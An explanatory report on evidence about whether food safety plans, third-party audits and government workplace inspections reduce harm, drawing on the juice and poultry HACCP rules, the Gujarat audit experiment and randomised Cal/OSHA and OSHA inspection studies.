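These figures make FDA's inspection record look somewhat better than it was, because FDA counted visits towards its targets even when the inspector found the factory closed and inspected no food. Such visits made up nearly a third of the domestic inspections it counted. Some were useful because they showed that a company had gone out of business.

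FDA averaged 917 foreign inspections a year against a target of 19,200, and officials called that target unrealistic. At the average rate, FDA would need more than 130 years to visit each of the roughly 125,000 foreign facilities once.

Because of missed inspections, the FDA often has little recent information about whether a company is following its food safety plan. Missed inspections don't show that the rules failed, since companies may follow their plans anyway.

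### Why the national figures can't settle it

The national illness figures seem to count against the Act. *Researchers find little if any progress toward reducing foodborne illness* (Beach, 2026) reports that the country met none of its foodborne illness targets for 2020. *Fewer resources and funding cuts contributing to spike in foodborne illnesses* (Noguchi, 2026) describes a record outbreak of cyclosporiasis, a parasitic intestinal infection, in the summer of 2026, which investigators tied to iceberg lettuce. Recalls that summer covered hundreds of products, according to *E. coli, Salmonella, Cyclospora* (Schneid, 2026).

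These figures are poor evidence of whether the Act worked, and lower figures would have been too. One reason is that most people with food poisoning never get a laboratory test, so the recorded total depends heavily on how many do and how good the tests are. Suppose 30,000 people fall ill one year and laboratories confirm one case in 30, so 1,000 cases are recorded. A few years later, a new rule has cut illness by a fifth, to 24,000, but doctors order more tests and laboratories confirm one case in 24. The recorded total is still 1,000, so the rule appears to have had no effect.

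Laboratories have adopted faster tests that detect a microbe without growing it first. They also now read the whole genome of the bacteria from each patient, which lets investigators link cases in different states to one outbreak. The CDC working group thought that both changes might be increasing the number of illnesses and outbreaks that officials detect, so it urged CDC to quantify the effect.

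The totals also include many illnesses that the Act could not have prevented. The Act doesn't cover most meat and poultry, which the Department of Agriculture regulates, and a sick cook can contaminate a meal made from safe ingredients. Researchers can narrow the count to outbreaks traced to foods covered by a particular rule, but outbreaks account for only a small fraction of food poisoning, and states differ in how they report them.

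Recalls are even harder to interpret. A company that starts testing its products properly will find more contamination and may recall more food, so a rise in recalls could mean that food has become more dangerous or that companies are catching more contamination. Members of the working group suggested better measures. FDA could regularly test particular foods and compare the results with a baseline, or companies could report contaminated batches they caught before shipping.

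Meanwhile, one of the best sources of illness data has shrunk. FoodNet, a network of ten state health departments working with federal agencies, has tracked foodborne infections since the mid-1990s. Its staff audit laboratories to make sure they report every diagnosed case, so its figures are more comparable over time than those from ordinary reporting. On July 1, 2025, CDC cut the number of pathogens the network must track from eight to two, Salmonella and the *E. coli* strains that produce Shiga toxin. Reporting became optional for the other six, which include Listeria, Campylobacter and Cyclospora, the parasite behind the 2026 lettuce outbreak. CDC's talking points suggested that reduced funding was the reason, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program*. CDC's *About FoodNet* attributes the change partly to other systems that now monitor the same infections.

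The 2024 Listeria outbreak in Boar's Head deli meat sickened at least 61 people in 19 states and was linked to ten deaths. Maryland's health department, a FoodNet partner, supplied key evidence connecting the illnesses to the meat, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Food & Agriculture*. Federal rules already required meat plants to have HACCP plans. That requirement did not prevent this outbreak, but we can't tell from one outbreak how many others the requirement prevented.

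The cut may harm outbreak detection less than critics fear. CDC points out that FoodNet was never designed to detect outbreaks, other programmes detect most of them, and Maryland and Minnesota have said they will keep tracking all eight pathogens. The cut will probably do more harm to evaluation. If some states stop counting Listeria cases thoroughly while others continue, researchers will find it harder to tell whether a later change in the figures reflects safer food or less thorough counting.

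### Juice

The evidence is much better for the juice rule, which covered one kind of product. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year from products containing juice, and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs. The paper uses a difference-in-differences comparison and CDC data on foodborne illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008.

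Better testing should not distort the result, as long as it affected juice and the comparison group equally. The study also measured illness instead of compliance. The effect was too small to detect in national totals. CDC estimates that 48 million Americans get food poisoning each year, so 500 fewer cases is a drop of about 0.001%.

The before-and-after comparison may be misleading. FDA wrote the rule after several juice outbreaks, some of which affected children. If those were unusually bad years, illnesses from juice would probably have fallen even without a rule, and comparing juice with other foods would not correct for this. The data also cover only about four years before the rule took effect. Because a single large outbreak can sicken hundreds of people, the "before" figure may depend on a handful of outbreaks.

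Another complication would make the estimate too low. From 1998, FDA required a warning label on juice that had not been treated to kill nearly all harmful microbes. Some companies may have started treating their juice to avoid the label, in which case part of the benefit came before the plans were compulsory.

The bigger question is whether the plans deserve the credit. The rule also required processors to cut the most relevant harmful microbe in their juice by a factor of 100,000. Microbiologists call this a 5-log reduction, because 100,000 is 10 to the power of 5:

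microbes left = microbes at the start ÷ 10⁵

A tank with a million dangerous bacteria would end up with about ten. If each bottle started with 1,000, about one bottle in a hundred would still contain a live bacterium. Reductions at different stages multiply, so a citrus processor could cut the bacteria a hundredfold by treating the surface of the fruit and a thousandfold by heating the juice. To stop companies from gaming the figure, FDA's scientific advisers recommended that processors start counting only after washing the fruit and removing damaged pieces, and that the whole reduction take place in one facility.

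The juice rule combined management-based regulation with a very demanding performance standard. FDA had considered requiring pasteurisation but decided to let companies choose their method. However, the National Food Processors Association, an industry group, said that a 100,000-fold reduction would clearly require pasteurisation or an equivalent treatment, according to Just Food. The association had wanted FDA to require such treatment for all juice, which it believed would work better than requiring HACCP alone.

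The standard probably explains most of the result. A company that pasteurised its juice properly would have prevented most of the danger even with a mediocre plan, whereas one that sold raw juice could still have poisoned people despite an excellent plan. The plan matters when equipment fails, because monitoring detects the failure and corrective action keeps the affected juice out of shops.

Minor and Parrett's estimate is for the rule as a whole, so it can't separate these two effects. In principle, researchers could isolate the plan's effect by studying companies that already pasteurised their juice, since the plan was the main change for them. But those companies presumably caused few illnesses before the rule, so there may not be enough cases to detect an improvement. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the 2015 preventive controls rule, which requires similar plans but sets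 no comparable standard for most foods.

### Poultry

The 1996 rule for meat and poultry also combined plans with a numerical limit. It required federally inspected slaughterhouses and processors to adopt HACCP, as Crutchfield, Buzby and colleagues describe in *An Economic Assessment of Food Safety Regulations*. It also limited the share of a plant's samples that could test positive for Salmonella. The Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) collected the samples, so plants could not pass just by keeping good records.

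Michael Williams and Eric Ebel of FSIS estimated the rule's effects for broilers, which are chickens raised for meat. The share of contaminated carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, as plants phased in the rule. They calculated that broilers caused about 190,000 fewer Salmonella illnesses in 2000 than in 1995, according to the NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter. Contamination fell by only another 13% between 2000 and 2007, and the estimated effect on illness was not statistically significant.

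The 190,000 figure is far larger than anything claimed for juice, but the evidence behind it is weaker. Williams and Ebel compared the years before and after the rule, with no comparison group of chicken plants that were not subject to it. If people also began to cook chicken more carefully in the late 1990s, some of the reduction in illness attributed to the rule could have come from that change. The estimate's accuracy also depends on how closely the number of illnesses prevented is related to the fall in contamination.

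Later experience gives reason to doubt that connection. Salmonella on chicken parts fell by 75% between 2012 and 2020, according to a federal advisory committee's report, *Response to Questions Posed by the Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2023). Yet Salmonella illnesses did not fall by a similar amount, nor did the share that officials attributed to poultry. FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2024) acknowledges that the limits reduced contamination but "have yet to have an observable impact on human illness rates".

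| Period | Salmonella contamination | Salmonella illness |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | Broiler carcasses: down 56% | An estimated 190,000 fewer cases a year from broilers by 2000 |
| 2000–2007 | Broiler carcasses: down 13% | No statistically significant effect |
| 2012–2020 | Chicken parts: down 75% | No matching fall |

FSIS told the committee that infections from poultry had not meaningfully fallen over 25 years. That is hard to reconcile with a drop of 190,000 cases by 2000, unless the early gain later disappeared or the model's estimate was too high.

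Americans' chicken consumption also rose 29%, from 77 pounds per person in 2000 to a projected 100 pounds in 2023. But FSIS (2024) puts the fall in poultry contamination since the limits began at 50%. With half the contamination and 29% more chicken, each person still eats about 36% less contaminated chicken than before, so higher consumption alone can't explain why illness didn't fall.

The committee's report suggests a better explanation, that the test measured the wrong thing. FSIS recorded only whether a sample contained any Salmonella, but some types are much more likely than others to make people ill, and a heavily contaminated piece of chicken is more dangerous than one with a few bacteria.

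Suppose 80 out of 1,000 chickens carry a fairly harmless type of bacteria and 20 carry a dangerous one. A plant that eliminates the harmless type from 60 chickens cuts its recorded contamination by 60%, from 100 chickens to 40, but prevents hardly any illness. Counts of hours violations in trucking can also fall without much reduction in harm.

This seems to be part of what happened. Many farms vaccinated chickens against a type called Typhimurium, and infections from it declined, but the proportion of illnesses from two other types, Enteritidis and Infantis, rose. The committee recommended comparing the types found in patients with those found on poultry every two or three years, to check whether the industry's methods were favouring the types they didn't kill.

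The evidence of no effect on illness also has weaknesses. FSIS relies partly on the rate of Salmonella infection from all sources, and *Sources, Transmission, and Control of Salmonella in Vertically Integrated Broiler Chicken Production* attributes only about 19% of foodborne cases to chicken. If a rule halved the illnesses from a food with that share, the total would fall by about a tenth, and better testing could hide a fall of that size by detecting more cases. Estimates of poultry's share would be less affected by this problem, but they come from outbreaks and have wide margins of error. Some benefit may therefore have gone undetected, although one would expect a 75% fall in a real hazard to have some measurable effect on illness.

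Publicity may have done as much as the plans to clean up the plants. In 2006 FSIS began giving each plant a simple rating based on its Salmonella tests, and from 2008 to 2010 it published the names of plants with mediocre or poor results. Restaurant chains and other large buyers could then see which suppliers to avoid. The share of positive samples fell by about 30% from 2006 to 2008 and by about 60% from 2006 to 2010, according to the USDA Economic Research Service (2017). Plants had already been under HACCP for years, so the plan requirement is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop.

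The researchers could not account for safety standards that large customers imposed on their suppliers, which may have caused some of the improvement. They also found that plants with poor results had 49 to 1 odds of doing better the next year. Part of that is probably luck, since a plant can fail because inspectors happened to pick an unusually bad set of birds, and the next set will usually be better.

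In August 2024 FSIS proposed barring companies from selling raw chicken or ground turkey that contained both at least ten Salmonella bacteria per gram and any trace of the types most likely to cause serious illness. FSIS estimated that this would cost the industry $16.4 million a year and bring benefits of $20.5 million. It withdrew the proposal in April 2025.

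## Can auditors paid by the firms they audit be made reliable?

The FDA visits most food plants too rarely to know whether they follow their safety plans, and regulators in other fields have the same problem. Many regulators, along with large retailers and brands, rely instead on third-party auditors, who may lose a client if they report too many problems.

The best evidence that auditors paid by the firms they audit can be made reliable comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers and the pollution regulator changed how auditors got their work and their pay. False reports fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest plants polluted less. Studies of supplier factories and company accounts also find that auditors report more problems when they depend less on the client or when someone checks their work. But those studies mostly measured what auditors reported, so they provide little evidence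 about harm.

### Gujarat's old system

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

The scheme's written rules were strict. Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

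But plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the average plant paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the board ignored them, and lost.

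### The experiment

The researchers, working with the board, began with 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned half of the plants in each region to a new audit system. They then removed plants that turned out to be exempt from audits, using the same criteria for both groups. That left 233 plants in the new system and 240 in the old one, most of them small or medium-sized textile factories.

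The new system ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which the study funded. This was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but not where or when.
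4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants in the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions under both systems.

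Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, the fine dust and soot from boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% were in that range.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who measured honestly and altered only the bad results would have had no reason to make a clean plant look worse, so many had apparently just written down a number that would pass.

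Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, as auditors in the new system put 39% of plants just under the limit for particulates, while the back-checks put 14% there.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

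### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. To combine readings for different pollutants, they expressed each one in standard deviations, which measure how widely readings vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the new system | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants | −0.21 standard deviations | Yes |
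| Water pollutants | −0.30 standard deviations | Weakly |
| Air pollutants | −0.05 standard deviations | No |
| Share of readings within the limit | +2.7 percentage points | No |

*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports that air and water pollution fell by 28% overall, but the experiment provides good evidence only for water. Plants could have lowered their readings by diluting their wastewater, but its volume did not change, so they did discharge less pollution.

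Pollution fell while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions and most of them were so far over the limit that they remained over it. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so a plant slightly over the limit could expect little to happen if its auditor reported honestly.

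The pollution result is less secure than the result for false reports. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because they think the extreme readings were probably genuine, given those plants' long records of violations and other high readings.

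The researchers also measured the plants' pollution, but not whether people nearby became healthier. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but the benefit figure depends on assumptions about how much damage each unit of pollution does. This is still stronger evidence than exists for most compliance instruments, because a randomised trial measured the reform's effect on both the audit reports and the pollution itself.

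### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show the effect of each of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all four. The researchers judged the sample too small to test the changes separately. Testing all 16 possible combinations would have left only about 30 plants for each.

They also expected the effect of each change to depend on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win an auditor work even with occasional back-checks. If auditors got higher pay but nobody checked their work, they could take the money and keep inventing numbers.

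A simple model shows why the back-checks might matter so much. An auditor who cares only about money will file a false report if

gain from lying > chance of getting caught × loss if caught

Suppose a plant offers an auditor an extra 20,000 rupees for a clean report, and losing certification would cost the auditor 500,000 rupees (both figures are invented). With a 1% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is only 5,000 rupees, so the auditor gains by lying, but a 20% chance raises the expected loss to 100,000 rupees, well above the payment. Gujarat's old system already threatened to strike auditors off, but the threat was weak because hardly anyone checked their reports. The risk of getting caught also grows with repeated lying. An auditor who lies at ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding them all.

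There is some evidence on two of the changes, though not from random assignment. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Something else could have changed at the new-system plants then, but the timing is consistent with an effect of the pay. After surprise back-checks began at plants in the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at other plants in that system, presumably because they realised those plants might be checked too.

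A regulator that adopts only random assignment therefore can't count on an 80% fall in false reports.

### Did the reform last?

The board adopted most of the package. 3ie, the development research funder that supported the study, reports that the board approved the changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. Each plant gets a randomly assigned auditor, fees are set in advance, and academic auditors recheck the work. 3ie does not list pay for accuracy among the changes. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors across the state, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits which plant. Plants now pay the fixed fee.

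A later review was much less encouraging. In 2022 India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined 26 environmental audits from 2017–18 and 2018–19 in *Other important issues*, a chapter of its report on air pollution in Gujarat. Only six of the audits calculated the plant's total air pollution, and five of those got it wrong. The auditors' air samples did not match the data from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. The public could not see the audits. The national auditor concluded that the "very purpose" of the scheme was defeated.

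This doesn't establish that auditors had gone back to inventing numbers. Emissions vary from day to day, so two honest measurements can differ. The review looked at power stations, refineries and other large plants, while the experiment covered smaller ones. Gujarat's government also replied that its limits apply to the concentration of a pollutant, not to the total amount.

The review suggests that the board was paying little attention to the audits, since it did not ask the auditors about the missing data. It may not have had enough staff to follow up. The state abolished 223 of the board's posts in February 2018. From 2007–08 to 2019–20, the number of pollution samples the board analysed rose by about 25%, while the number of permits it had granted more than tripled. In the experiment, plants cleaned up because they expected penalties. If they stop expecting penalties, honest audits will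 probably do little to reduce pollution.

India's National Clean Air Programme nevertheless encouraged other states to adopt the modified scheme, and the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the experiment in guidance for its regulators. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require random assignment of auditors. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and their list of auditors' duties includes audits assigned by the company behind the project, which seems to conflict with random assignment. They also bar auditors with family or financial ties to the project. (A later section describes Illinois's independence rules for AI auditors.) Such bans don't address the audit fee, which was the problem in Gujarat.

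### High scores before deadly outbreaks

Private audits are common in the food industry, where most retailers make their suppliers pay for them. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) reviews outbreaks of foodborne illness at companies that had passed their audits. It also notes that companies often choose the cheapest quote, which usually means the auditor spends less time on site. The plants in Gujarat also chose the cheapest audits.

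The best-known case is Peanut Corporation of America. In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". The trade magazine Food Engineering reports that the plant scored 910 out of 1,000 in that audit and 91 out of 100 in a second firm's audit a month later. A *Salmonella* outbreak from the company's peanut products then sickened 691 people and killed nine. Records later showed that the company's own tests had found *Salmonella* as early as June 2007.

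The food company Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the same plant in 2002, and one congressman said they found it filthy, according to Medical Xpress' *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (2009). Nestlé also audited Peanut Corporation's Texas plant in 2006 and found serious pest problems. Nestlé USA refused to buy from Peanut Corporation and had no recalls in the outbreak, although two Nestlé affiliates did. In a statement carried by SooToday, Bart Stupak, who chaired the congressional hearing, argued that auditors reached completely different conclusions when Peanut Corporation wasn't paying them.

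That may be right, but the comparison is imperfect. Nestlé's visits were years earlier, and one was to a different plant. State inspectors, whom the company did not pay, also found only minor problems at Blakely. The AIB auditor was an expert in fresh produce who did not know that peanuts could carry *Salmonella*, and the company knew in advance when auditors were coming. Either of these could have led an honest auditor to miss the contamination.

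The two audit firms had also recorded some concerns, including mould, maintenance problems and a lack of leadership in quality assurance, but a customer who looked only at the score would have missed them.

The theory that auditors lie to please clients fits the case of Jensen Farms, a Colorado cantaloupe grower, even less well. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) summarises a congressional investigation. A private auditor gave the farm 95% in August 2010, and another gave it 96% in July 2011, a few weeks before its melons were linked to a *Listeria* outbreak. The outbreak had killed 32 people by February 2012, according to Garry, a trade journalist.

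The second auditor had noticed that the farm put no chlorine or other disinfectant in its wash water. FDA later named the lack of disinfectant as a probable cause of the contamination. But the audit firm deducted points only for breaking regulations, and FDA's advice on washing melons was guidance. "Guidelines are opinions," the firm's president told investigators, and "regulations are law." The president had carried out the 2010 audit himself and advised the farm to replace its cooling equipment. The farm bought a used potato-washing machine partly on that advice, and FDA named the machine as another probable cause.

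Random assignment and back-checks would not have helped here, because a second auditor using the same checklist would probably have given the farm about the same score. In Gujarat, everyone agreed on what to measure, and the reforms targeted auditors who lied about the results. In food, the auditor may be measuring the wrong thing, as FSIS did when it counted contaminated chickens without checking which bacteria they carried.

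These cases can't show that food audits are worthless, because we hear about audits only when something goes wrong. Suppose auditors rate 900 of 1,000 plants superior, and each of those plants has a 1% chance of causing an outbreak each year, compared with 3% for the other 100. The plants rated superior would cause nine of the twelve expected outbreaks, even though the ratings are useful for predicting risk.

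Judging the audits would require comparing outbreak rates at plants with high and low scores, and Powell and colleagues found no study that had done this. They cite a similar study of more than 160,000 government inspections of restaurants in Tennessee, which found no difference in scores between restaurants linked to outbreaks and other restaurants. They also describe a ten-year study of American railroads, in which high audit scores were somewhat associated with better legal compliance but not necessarily with better safety.

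Even an accurate food audit may prevent little harm if its findings don't reach regulators and other buyers. Nestlé knew in 2002 that Peanut Corporation's Blakely plant was in a terrible state, and it bought elsewhere. Federal law did not require companies to tell the government what their auditors found, and other manufacturers kept buying from Peanut Corporation for years.

### Who finds more problems in factories?

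Global brands commission audits of their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, excessive hours and safety hazards. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

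Nobody back-checked these audits, so the true number of violations is unknown. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run and so have fewer violations. The other results are harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious reason why better factories would get less experienced or all-male teams. The same factory would probably get a different report depending on who inspected it.

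This suggests that changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. Brands could also train auditors better, mix the teams and stop sending the same auditor back to a factory. These changes should produce fuller reports, but brands would still have to get factories to fix the hazards reported, such as blocked fire exits. The study did not independently measure injuries or working conditions.

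### Inspecting financial auditors

American companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act left this arrangement in place but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors and punish bad work. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had wanted companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

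A PCAOB inspection is a kind of back-check, except that inspectors review the auditor's files instead of auditing the company again. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Some foreign governments kept the inspectors out, so the study could compare auditors who were open to inspection with auditors who were not. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings manipulation.

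Countries that keep American inspectors out may differ from other countries in ways that affect auditing, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, instead compared audit firms as their inspection results changed over time. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on its clients' controls.

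DeFond and Lennox found that the increase in adverse opinions included companies whose accounts contained misstatements at the time. These companies deserved the adverse opinion, so the increase was not only due to auditors failing clients to satisfy inspectors. Audit fees also rose, probably because auditors were doing more work.

Financial audits are supposed to prevent investors from losing money because of false company accounts. Neither study measured those losses directly. The closest measure is the fall in earnings manipulation, which concerns what companies did and not just what auditors wrote, but researchers have to infer manipulation from patterns in the accounts. The studies provide decent evidence that inspections can improve audits even when the client still pays the auditor, which the Gujarat experiment could not test.

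### Reputation and liability

Defenders of client-paid audits argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. If an auditor approves a plant that then poisons people, the auditor's other clients will leave and the victims may sue, so a sensible auditor will be honest.

Reputation can keep auditors honest only if their mistakes come to light and their customers want the truth. In Gujarat the customers were the plants, which mostly wanted to pass, so a reputation for leniency was valuable. Even so, the researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, perhaps because a few plants wanted a report that the regulator would believe. But this reward was too small to stop auditors from falsifying more than a quarter of their readings.

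Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a market with only a few large audit firms, because each has more to lose. They doubt that this is enough without oversight, and point to credit rating agencies, which are few, famous and mostly paid by the companies they rate. One study they cite compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

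Reputation and legal liability probably give auditors of company accounts stronger reasons to be accurate than they give other auditors. A handful of firms do most of the large audits, investors read the results, bankruptcies expose some of the errors, and shareholders can sue. Inspections still seem to have improved these audits, so reputation and liability alone had not made them as reliable as they could be.

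Liability is likely to be weaker in food safety. A sick person has to trace the illness to a plant, which investigators often can't do, and then show that the auditor was at fault. Liability may also encourage auditors to promise less instead of inspecting more thoroughly. The head of the company responsible for the Jensen Farms audits said they only assessed whether a client met "current baseline industry standards", and that pushing clients towards best practice would make his company "a rogue element".

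Reputation keeps auditors honest more effectively when the customer who hires the auditor would suffer from a bad audit. Nestlé would have had to recall its own products if its auditors had wrongly approved Peanut Corporation, so it had a strong reason to want an accurate audit. People who live downstream of a textile plant also want accurate audits, but they don't hire the auditor and may never learn which plant made them ill. A back-check can expose a false report within a couple of weeks, without waiting for someone to be hurt.

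## Do inspections reduce injuries more than written safety programmes?

Government inspectors can issue citations and fines, whereas private auditors can usually only report what they find. The evidence on whether government inspections make American workplaces safer is unusually good, because regulators selected some workplaces for inspection at random.

Injuries fell by about 9% at California firms chosen at random for inspection. California also requires every employer to have a written safety programme. Injuries did not detectably fall at workplaces that inspectors cited only for lacking the document, but they seem to have fallen at workplaces cited for failing to do what the programme requires, such as training workers. This suggests that inspections reduce injuries more than written programmes do, but nobody has compared the two directly, and laws that required factories to plan how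 to cut pollution did reduce toxic releases.

### Inspections by lottery

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often come after an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit can make inspections look more effective than they are, because a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next (regression to the mean), whether or not an inspector comes.

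From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 that Cal/OSHA had not chosen. All had a single site and at least ten employees. Each control firm was in the same industry and region as its inspected counterpart and had gone at least two years without an inspection. If several firms qualified, the researchers took the one closest in size.

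After the inspections, injuries fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% relative to the control firms. The lower injury rate lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

The researchers also checked whether inspections had hurt the firms. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress about the study, said 4.4% of the inspected firms had not survived until 2006, compared with 5.6% of the control firms, a gap that could easily be chance. The estimated effect on employment was +2.7% (95% confidence interval −0.5% to +5.8%), so large job losses are unlikely. The interval for sales was much wider (−8.4% to +8.8%), so inspected firms could have lost a fair amount of business.

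Reported injuries can fall because workplaces become safer or because people report fewer injuries. Most earlier studies used the injury logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order the employer to improve them, so an inspection can increase recorded injuries. In the late 1980s, regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

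To avoid this problem, Levine and his colleagues counted claims for workers' compensation, which pays for injured workers' medical care and lost wages. Levine argued that an inspection doesn't change anyone's incentive to record these claims. That is probably mostly right, although a manager might still discourage workers from claiming just after an inspection.

The cost figures also suggest that hidden injuries don't explain the result. A cut finger is easier to hide than a crushed hand, so hiding injuries would remove mostly cheap claims and raise the average cost of the rest. Instead, the average cost per claim fell by about 18% (0.74 ÷ 0.906 = 0.82). A few very expensive claims can change that figure a lot, but Toffel also said that both small and large injuries had declined (Blanding, 2012, *OSHA Inspections*).

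The study was not quite the randomised controlled trial Levine described. The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had picked but not the full list it had picked from, so they had to find the control firms by matching. Some control firms may have been listed for a visit that inspectors decided not to make, so CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's service for reviewing research, rated the causal evidence only "moderate". It noted that the two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the later gap.

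### A larger federal trial

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also used a lottery to choose workplaces for inspection, and it recorded both those selected and those not selected. From 2001 to 2010, it drew up yearly lists of workplaces with high injury rates. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random.

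Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Their main analysis, which they had specified in advance, gave a smaller effect that matches the California result less closely than the 9% does.

*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that serious injuries fell by 3% at workplaces chosen for inspection, over the inspection year and the following three years. At the workplaces OSHA actually inspected, the estimated drop was 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

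Part of the difference between 4% and 9% comes from workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later. OSHA inspected about 80% of the chosen workplaces over the period, but also 24% of the others, so the inspection rates differed by only 56 percentage points. If an inspection has the same effect whenever it happens, its effect is about 3% ÷ 0.56, or a little over 5%. The published 9% must also depend on other choices in the analysis, which followed workplaces for a year longer. I would not treat it as independent confirmation of California's 9.4%.

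Under-reporting is also a bigger worry here, because the injury figures came from employers' own logs. Inspectors told employers that they had come because the workplace's injury rate was high, so an employer could try to avoid another visit by preventing injuries or by not recording them.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that an inspection could lead employers to report more injuries or fewer. They focused on injuries that kept someone off work, which employers are more likely to report accurately than minor ones. OSHA also audited a random sample of employers' reports. Li and Singleton (2017) compared workplaces whose injury rates fell just above and just below OSHA's cutoff for inspection. They also found that inspections reduced injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a job transfer.

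### California's written programmes

Since July 1991, California has required nearly every employer to have a written Injury and Illness Prevention Program. The programme must name the people responsible for it and include procedures for finding and correcting hazards, investigating injuries, training workers and hearing their concerns. Like a food safety plan, it leaves most of the details to the employer.

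California inspectors have to check the employer's safety programme in almost every inspection. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that about 25% of inspections led to a citation under the rule requiring such a programme. But roughly four in five of these citations were only for failing to have a written programme. Inspectors cited a failure to carry out a specific part of the programme in about 5% of all inspections.

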